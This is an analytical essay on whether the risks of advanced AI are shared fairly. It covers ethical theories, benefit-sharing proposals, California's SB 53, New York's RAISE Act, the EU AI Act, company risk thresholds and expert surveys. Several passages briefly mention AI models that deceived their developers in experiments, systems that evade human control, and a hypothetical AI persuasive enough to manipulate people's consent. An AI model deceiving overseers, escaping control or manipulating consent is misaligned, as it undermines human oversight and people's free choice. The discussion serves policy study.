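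### Hansson's rule and the AI gamble

Under Hansson's rule, a person's right not to face a risk can be overridden only if the risk belongs to an equitable social system that works to her advantage. The first difficulty is that AI development may not be such a system. Drivers expose one another to danger under shared rules, whereas a developer in California can endanger a farmer in Ghana who does nothing to endanger the developer.

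Suppose we waive this condition and look at the advantages. If the farmer has L years left and the risk is x, she needs at least

L / (1 − x)

years after a successful launch to come out ahead. With 40 years left and a 10% risk, this is a little over 44 years. At a 50% risk, it is 80. Without a share in the new medicine she falls short, and the launch violates her right, however much the average person gains.

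Hansson requires more than this minimum. If she gets 45 years and the developer gets 1,400, they resemble the two classes in his unjust society. The rule also makes it harder to choose a convenient baseline. In the earlier example, launching immediately at a 50% risk gives people much better prospects than never launching, but worse ones on average than waiting nine years. A company could not call the immediate launch fair merely because it is better than having no superintelligence.

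Companies sometimes defend building an advanced AI system by saying that a competitor would build it if they didn't. If this is true, one company's decision adds less risk than it seems to. But every company can say the same, and then no one takes responsibility for the total risk. Häggström compares this with a game in which each player defects because the others might, which leaves them all worse off. As James argued about traffic, those who share responsibility for regulating a dangerous activity would at least have to try to reach an agreement.

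### The contractualist tests and the AI gamble

Contractualists ask whether we can justify a risk to each person. One of their two tests, the ex ante test, can permit such a gamble, although they would seem to be its natural opponents. If everyone would get the full 1,400 years, a launch at any risk below 97% raises each person's life expectancy, so nobody has an ex ante complaint against it.

Ex post, a person whom the launch kills loses 40 years, and the probability of this is x. If nobody launches, a person misses 1,360 years that they would have had with a probability of 1 − x. The two discounted complaints are equal when

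40x = 1,360(1 − x)

which again gives 97%. The tests agree because everyone shares the same fate. Neither counts eight billion deaths as a stronger complaint than one, so neither has a special objection to extinction.

If people's prospects differ, the tests can recommend even less caution than Bostrom does. Suppose the choice is again between launching now at a 50% risk and waiting nine years for a 32% risk. A patient with one year to live can expect 700 years if the launch happens now and one year if it doesn't. A healthy young woman who is sure to survive the wait can expect 700 years if the launch happens now and about 963 if it happens later. She loses 263 expected years if the launch is early, while the patient loses 699 if it is delayed. A contractualist who compares ex ante complaints one at a time would launch now because the patient's complaint is larger, although the average person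 would do better to wait.

One way to lower the break-even risk is to give priority to avoiding harm, as Keating does. The patient asks for help, whereas the young woman asks others not to endanger her life. If taking a year of life from someone is a greater wrong than failing to provide one, the break-even risk falls, but slowly. Even if a lost year counted a hundred times as much as a year not gained, two people with Bostrom's average prospects would have to accept a risk of 25%. To bring the figure down to Aaronson's 2%, a lost year would have to count about 1,700 times as much. A contractualist who wants a much lower limit has to either treat some risks of death as unacceptable whatever the benefit, or doubt the promise of 1,400 years.

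The tests are more useful for deciding how to share the benefits. Suppose the risk is 10% and half of humanity would have no access to the medicine. A member of that half has 36 expected years without access and 1,260 with it. If the medicine is cheap to supply, her complaint against being denied it is much stronger than anyone's complaint against supplying it. A contractualist can therefore reject a launch without guaranteed access in favour of one with it, even if most people would be better off with either launch than with none.

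Neither test addresses the fact that a few executives decide for everyone else. On Maheshwari and Nyholm's republican account, people lack freedom if others can endanger them at will and they cannot contest it. This objection would apply even to a launch that improved everyone's prospects. It requires that someone other than the developers have the power to stop them, but it does not by itself rule out building superintelligence.

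### Shared risk as a reason to share the benefits

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, published six years before Bostrom's paper on timing, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. They argue that she will share the risk if someone builds a superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if all goes well.

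Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, which says that policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people whom others put at risk, not only those who are harmed. This matters most when compensation would be impossible afterwards, because the victims are dead or the company has too little money. Both would be true if humanity went extinct. The principle resembles Ferretti's levy on polluters, and they similarly warn against applying it so broadly that it discourages useful experiments.

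Paying people in advance for the risk would be expensive. At $10 million per statistical life, compensation for a one-in-a-million risk of death would be $10 per person, or $80 billion worldwide. For a 2% risk, it would be $200,000 per person, or $1,600 trillion in total, which is about twenty times the world's output in 2017 and more than any company could pay. This calculation applies a price meant for small risks to a large one, so it isn't strictly valid, but it suggests that developers could compensate people for a large risk only out of the gains from success.

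Those gains might be enough. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew by a factor of 50 to 75, 5% of its output would give everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. If a state became extremely rich, whether it gave the rest of the world 0.1% of its income or nothing could matter more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. They therefore think it most important to guarantee that the share is not zero.

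They also give a self-interested reason to agree early on sharing. As long as nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, almost everyone would benefit from insurance against being left out. Once a group succeeds, it has less reason to sign. It may also need other people less, since machines could replace their labour, and automated surveillance could keep a government in power without public support. A promise to share later is therefore worth little to the girl in Azerbaijan unless someone can enforce it after the launch.

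Meaningful consent may also become harder to get. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a system so persuasive that it could get almost anyone to accept almost any deal. A vote held after such a system existed would be weak evidence that people had freely consented, which is a reason to hold the vote earlier.

Sharing the benefits does not replace consent. The girl in Azerbaijan might be better off in expectation and still object that nobody asked her. And if the launch fails, she gets nothing. The principle makes the gamble fairer, but the risk may still not be worth taking.

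### People whom AI harms now

Some ethicists think the debate about extinction is unfair to people whom AI already harms. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that frightening predictions draw attention away from current harms. In a preliminary study they cite, the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race, ethnicity or gender. Biased systems also influence policing, hiring and student loans. These harms fall mainly on already disadvantaged people, whereas extinction would affect everyone.

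They also distrust those who set the agenda, because technology companies have a conflict of interest: they profit from AI and produce much of the writing on its ethics. Jecker and colleagues add that the people who speak for humanity's distant future are mostly white men from rich countries, who may mistake their own priorities for everyone's. These concerns are a good reason to involve more people in the debate, but they don't show that the risk is small. Häggström and others who fear extinction are also among the industry's harshest critics.

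The paper recommends taking the risk of extinction seriously alongside present harms, other global threats such as nuclear war and pandemics, and the benefits of AI in medicine. It argues that it is inconsistent to halt AI because of a risk of extinction while doing little about those other threats, which it assumes are at least as likely to cause extinction. Häggström would reject that assumption. Writing a year later, he could also point to laboratory experiments in which AI models had deceived their developers, so the case for the risk no longer rested only on speculation.

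The two concerns can compete for limited attention and money. A government with few experts might have to choose between having them test medical software for bias and having them study whether advanced models could escape human control. An ex ante contractualist would favour the patients if the bias exposed each of them to a much larger risk than AI takeover posed to anyone. This would rarely be true if the risk of extinction were 10%, but often true if it were one in a million. The fair division of resources therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows.

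Some remedies serve both groups. Jecker and colleagues want societies to spread the risks and benefits of AI fairly, with special attention to groups that earlier changes left behind. They give the example of Mozambique, where about 90% of people have no internet access, so the average household adds nothing to the data AI systems learn from. Developers are less likely to notice when a system works badly for such people. These households would lose as much as any in California if an advanced system killed everyone, but they have much less reason to expect a share of the cures AI might otherwise bring.

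## Do AI rules limit risk by fairness or by total harm?

The first American laws on catastrophic AI risk count victims without regard to who they are. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to developers of "frontier models", the AI models that take the most computing power to train.

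The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on an AI model covered by the law will contribute materially to a disaster. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the disaster as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's published text of the RAISE Act uses the same numbers. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or, without meaningful oversight, carries out a cyberattack or acts that amount to a crime such as murder or theft.

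If these laws covered chemical plants, their definition could apply only to site C. The plant at A would kill about forty people in forty years, but one at a time, so no single incident would be large enough to count. No incident at B would be large enough either, although its residents face 900 times the risk. C would count only if someone judged a one-in-a-million chance to be "material", and neither law sets a numerical threshold for that term.

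The definition also sets no limit on risk. It determines what developers must assess and disclose. Under the RAISE Act, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, summarise its assessments when it releases a model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* likewise leaves developers to define the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A company can comply with both laws despite a high risk if it describes that risk honestly and follows its own framework.

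An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. The 2026 amendment lowered the threshold number of victims but dropped the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

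The RAISE Act gives people exposed to the risk few powers. They can report an incident to the state, but the Act gives them no right to sue, and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028, officials will publish a yearly summary with the names removed. The Clean Air Act gave the residents of Southaven more power because it allows private lawsuits.

### What Europe requires

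The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act defines this risk by a model's impact on the EU market, including through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition covers more than casualties, and its reference to fundamental rights gives regulators a non-welfarist reason to act. But it does not require companies to compare how much of the risk each group carries.

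Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to estimate and model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything.

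The AI Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, come closest to addressing who bears a risk. Under Article 27, public bodies and some companies that use these systems will have to identify the groups a system is likely to affect and the specific harms those groups face. A bank would have to consider whether its software treats some applicants worse than others. The company that built the general-purpose model behind the software has no matching duty to identify which populations would suffer most if someone used the model to design a virus.

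### Abilities as stand-ins for risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that under established safety standards, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept before measuring it. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a practice network, but nobody has the records needed to estimate how often criminals would use it to break into real ones.

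*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds of three leading companies. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "High" level describes what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic dropped its undecided cyber category in February 2026 but continued to test for cyber abilities. The same model could therefore trigger safeguards at one company but not at another.

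The risk from a model depends on what it can do, who can use it, and whom they attack. A company that gives a model to fifty vetted customers creates less danger than one that lets anyone download it. An attack that a large bank would stop in minutes might close a small hospital for a week. Capability thresholds do not reflect that difference between victims.

Companies also measure "marginal risk", which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. For biological weapons, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, comparing the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from 2021 tools. But OpenAI's framework also takes account of what other companies have released. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warns that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

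Suppose a certain kind of attack kills 100 people a year on average, and each new model may add up to 10% to whatever the risk is at the time. After twenty releases, the expected deaths per year could be

100 × 1.1²⁰ ≈ 673

although no company has broken the rule. With the baseline fixed at 100, the first release would have used up the whole allowance.

A company can reasonably reply that withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. This is a good argument for a single release, but it doesn't justify the total risk from all releases, and the people at risk never agreed to let each increase become the baseline for judging the next.

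New York's law partly avoids this problem. It excludes harm from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of the same general type. A developer can therefore count a textbook as part of the baseline, but not a competitor's chatbot.

### One unit for all companies

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that every company would share. For attacks that people carry out with the help of AI, they begin with expected harm. For each kind of attack,

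expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed across cases. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $200 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, the expected harm becomes $360 million, so the model adds $160 million. The last step is to multiply this amount by a factor for access. If restricting the model to vetted users cuts its contribution to a tenth, it adds $16 million.

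Anterola and colleagues estimate that giving the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. Under their assumptions, a company would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to bring this below $1 billion. They present these figures as illustrations. The result depends on a baseline of $500 billion a year in worldwide cyber harm, which could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion, and the access multipliers are guesses. The estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders.

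The proposed threshold for cyber risk does not depend on these sums. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with a fixed amount of computing. No model completed the attack before 2026. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI's policy required safeguards for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. If both companies had used the proposed threshold, both models would have required stronger safeguards.

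For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a specific number. For AI that automates AI research, they propose watching for a jump in the rate of progress, because the resulting harm would not be limited to one kind.

A common threshold would make it harder for one company to undercut another, which helps everyone at risk. But expected harm is a total, so an extra $160 million in losses counts the same whether one bank loses it all or 160,000 pensioners lose $1,000 each. About 73% of the estimated cyber harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or money. Most of these crimes are small, so even billions of dollars in such losses might never include a single $1 billion incident of the kind that California and New York count as catastrophic.

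The biological model treats the victims simply as a "civilian population". A country with vaccines and intensive care would probably lose fewer people than one without them, and a planner would need to know this to protect the second country. Limiting access to AI can also shift risk. If only large companies can use the best AI model to repair their software, criminals may target clinics and town councils instead.

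An analyst could add these differences to the formula by modelling groups separately and giving some losses more weight, as in distributional cost-benefit analysis. A calculation of expected harm can therefore account for fairness, but only if someone explicitly includes it.

### The risk companies say they will accept

A risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation will accept. For example, a company might promise that its models will have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing more than 1,000 deaths. Outsiders could then dispute the number and notice if the company later raised it.

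Stelling and colleagues looked for such statements in the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. They rated each framework on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" but gave no way to measure them.

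The raters used a demanding standard, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the framework they treated as ideal. They judged written commitments, so a company could be safer or less safe than its score suggests. Companies have since revised their documents. Still, the low scores are not due only to an impossible ideal, since a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

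The law gives AI companies a reason to keep their promises about risk vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and New York has a similar penalty. A company that promises to keep risk "acceptable" can nearly always claim to have done so, which is harder if it has promised to keep the risk below 1 in 100,000. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by setting a minimum standard themselves or by requiring every framework to state a numerical risk limit.

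Even a precise tolerance might not require risk to be shared fairly. The promise in the example limits how often large disasters happen, but a company could keep it while a small group faced nearly all the danger.

### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent attempt to quantify AI risks across many categories, also covers who is exposed to them. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. There were three rounds, and 214 experts completed them all.

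The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

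With business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions, it fell for every risk but stayed above 10% for five and above 5% for the rest.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with precautions |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
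| Concentration of power | 11% |

Inequality and the concentration of power are problems of distribution. They would mostly fall outside the American definitions of catastrophic risk, because a few companies could gain control of an economy over several years without any single incident. Environmental harm can also build up gradually. The laws in California and New York therefore focus on the first two rows of the table.

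The experts also rated groups on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for dealing with it. They rated users and the public as the most vulnerable, usually at 4 or 5 out of 5, but gave the public only 2 or 3 for responsibility. General-purpose AI developers scored 4 or 5 for responsibility and 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues call this a moral hazard, because a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the burden while others receive most of the benefit. The groups do not separate rich people from poor people, or Californians from Mozambicans, so the study provides little evidence about fairness within the public.

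The probabilities are averages of expert opinion, so a few extreme answers can move them a long way. If eighteen experts say 2% and two say 90%, the average is 10.8%, although almost everyone thinks the risk is small. The experts in the study disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

The experts were also specialists in AI risk, and some had volunteered, so they may worry more than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for far larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues described practical precautions only briefly, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

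The study also counts very unequal harms as catastrophic. At $10 million per statistical life, a million deaths are valued at $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion financial loss that also qualifies. An expert who expected a $100 billion wave of fraud could therefore give the same answer as one who expected a million deaths. Adding up the probabilities for different risks could also count the same disaster more than once, because it could fall into several categories. The study is better evidence of which risks the experts consider most serious than of how likely a catastrophe is.

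### Borrowing a limit from factories

If companies won't say how much risk is acceptable, regulators could take a limit from another industry. The British ceiling for members of the public, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, is an obvious candidate because it gives everyone the same minimum protection. But if an AI threat exposed all eight billion people to that risk, the ceiling would tolerate

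8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000

expected deaths a year. A threat that would kill either everyone or no one could meet the limit and still have about a 1% chance of ending humanity within a century. A 12% chance of a million deaths over five years would pass easily, since it gives each person a yearly risk of about 3 in a million.

The traditional Dutch limit on large accidents, which tightens with the square of the death toll, has the opposite problem. For eight billion deaths, the highest permitted yearly frequency is

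0.001 / 8,000,000,000² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³

or about once in 64 billion trillion years. No test could show that a model was that safe. Dropping the extra weight for large accidents would still leave a limit of once in eight trillion years, hundreds of times the age of the universe.

The two limits differ by a factor of more than six billion billion because officials designed them for other purposes. The ceiling protects people who carry more risk than their neighbours. It works for factories because few people live very close to one. If 1,000 residents face the maximum risk, one dies every ten years on average. The ceiling does not depend on how many people are exposed, so it would stay the same if the whole world faced the risk. A regulator who copied only the numerical ceiling would also lose the British duty to keep reducing risks below it.

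The Dutch curve includes the number of deaths, but officials drew it for accidents at single plants. Anyone who extends it from a thousand deaths to eight billion assumes that the same trade-off holds at a scale nobody considered when choosing it. Regulators who apply the curve also judge an activity only by its own accidents. They would have to ban an AI system that had a tiny chance of causing extinction, even if it greatly reduced the chance of a pandemic.

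The ceiling is more useful for AI risks that fall on particular groups. Suppose hospitals adopt software that often misses heart disease in 20,000 patients whose medical histories are poorly recorded, raising their yearly risk of death by 1 in 5,000. This would cause an average of four more deaths a year. The table compares this case with the threat of a single disaster that exposes all eight billion people to a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death.

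| Measure | Threat to everyone | Faulty hospital software |
|---|---|---|
| American definitions of catastrophic risk | Counts, if the disaster is of a listed kind and the risk is foreseeable and material | Does not count, since the deaths are separate |
| Expected deaths per year | 800,000 | 4 |
| British ceiling | Just permitted | Forbidden, at twice the limit |
| Dutch accident curve | Forbidden | Does not apply, since the deaths are separate |

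A regulator who used only the ceiling would stop the software but allow the threat to everyone, while one who looked only for catastrophes would overlook the risk to the patients. Adding up expected deaths would show the difference in scale, but four deaths could seem too few to deserve attention beside 800,000, even if a small change to the software would prevent those four.

A risk ceiling for AI would have to cover the combined risk from all developers, as it would for several industrial plants in one neighbourhood. Regulators would then have to divide the permitted risk among the developers and decide whether a newcomer could claim a share that an older developer was already using.

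### Does human rights law already require precaution?

The legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges governments to regulate the threat of human extinction from AI, even if states have not agreed on a number for that risk.

Druzin and colleagues combine two parts of international law, the precautionary principle and the human right to life. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law that now extends beyond the environment to any existential threat. The right to life requires governments to take steps to protect people as well as to avoid killing them. If precaution applies to that duty, a government cannot refuse to act on AI merely because nobody knows how likely extinction is. Druzin and colleagues accept that most experts who warn of extinction do not claim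 it is probable.

Courts have sometimes combined protection of life with precaution. In January 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had violated the right to life by failing to deal with toxic waste that criminals had dumped and burned near Naples. The court did not require residents to prove exactly how the pollution had affected each person's health.

The argument is non-welfarist because every person has the right to life, and no one has to show that protecting it would increase total well-being. A farmer in Ghana has the same right as a developer in California. This would give people at risk a claim they lack under SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

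However, the precautionary principle may not bind states in this way. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. If it applies only where a treaty includes it, a government that has signed no such treaty on AI would have no precautionary duty that could become part of the right to life.

The uncertainty about AI also differs from that in the Italian case. Everyone knew that burning toxic waste was dangerous, even if the effect on a particular resident was unclear. But experts disagree about whether an AI system that could kill everyone is possible in the near future, and a court might find that threat too speculative. Druzin and colleagues can reply that it makes no sense to wait for a first case that could leave no survivors, which is a strong answer if the threat is realistic.

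Territory is a harder obstacle, because states owe human rights duties mainly to people on their own territory or under their control. In 2024 the same European court refused to hear climate complaints that young people in Portugal had brought against some thirty other governments. The farmer in Ghana would face a similar difficulty if she brought a claim against the United States. Her own government owes her protection, but it cannot inspect a laboratory in California, so it could do little more than press for a treaty.

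People can also use the right to life to argue against caution, since patients who would die during a delay have that right too. A defender of precaution could answer that these deaths would not end humanity. But that answer compares the sizes of two losses, and an individual right to life does not by itself provide a way to do this.

The proposed duty also leaves open how much protection is enough. Druzin and colleagues wrote that existing rules did not address AI's existential risk. The RAISE Act has since narrowed that gap by covering models that evade human control. If a court accepted Druzin and colleagues' argument, a government might still claim to have met its duty by passing a similar law, under which developers choose their own thresholds and tell the public about the risk.
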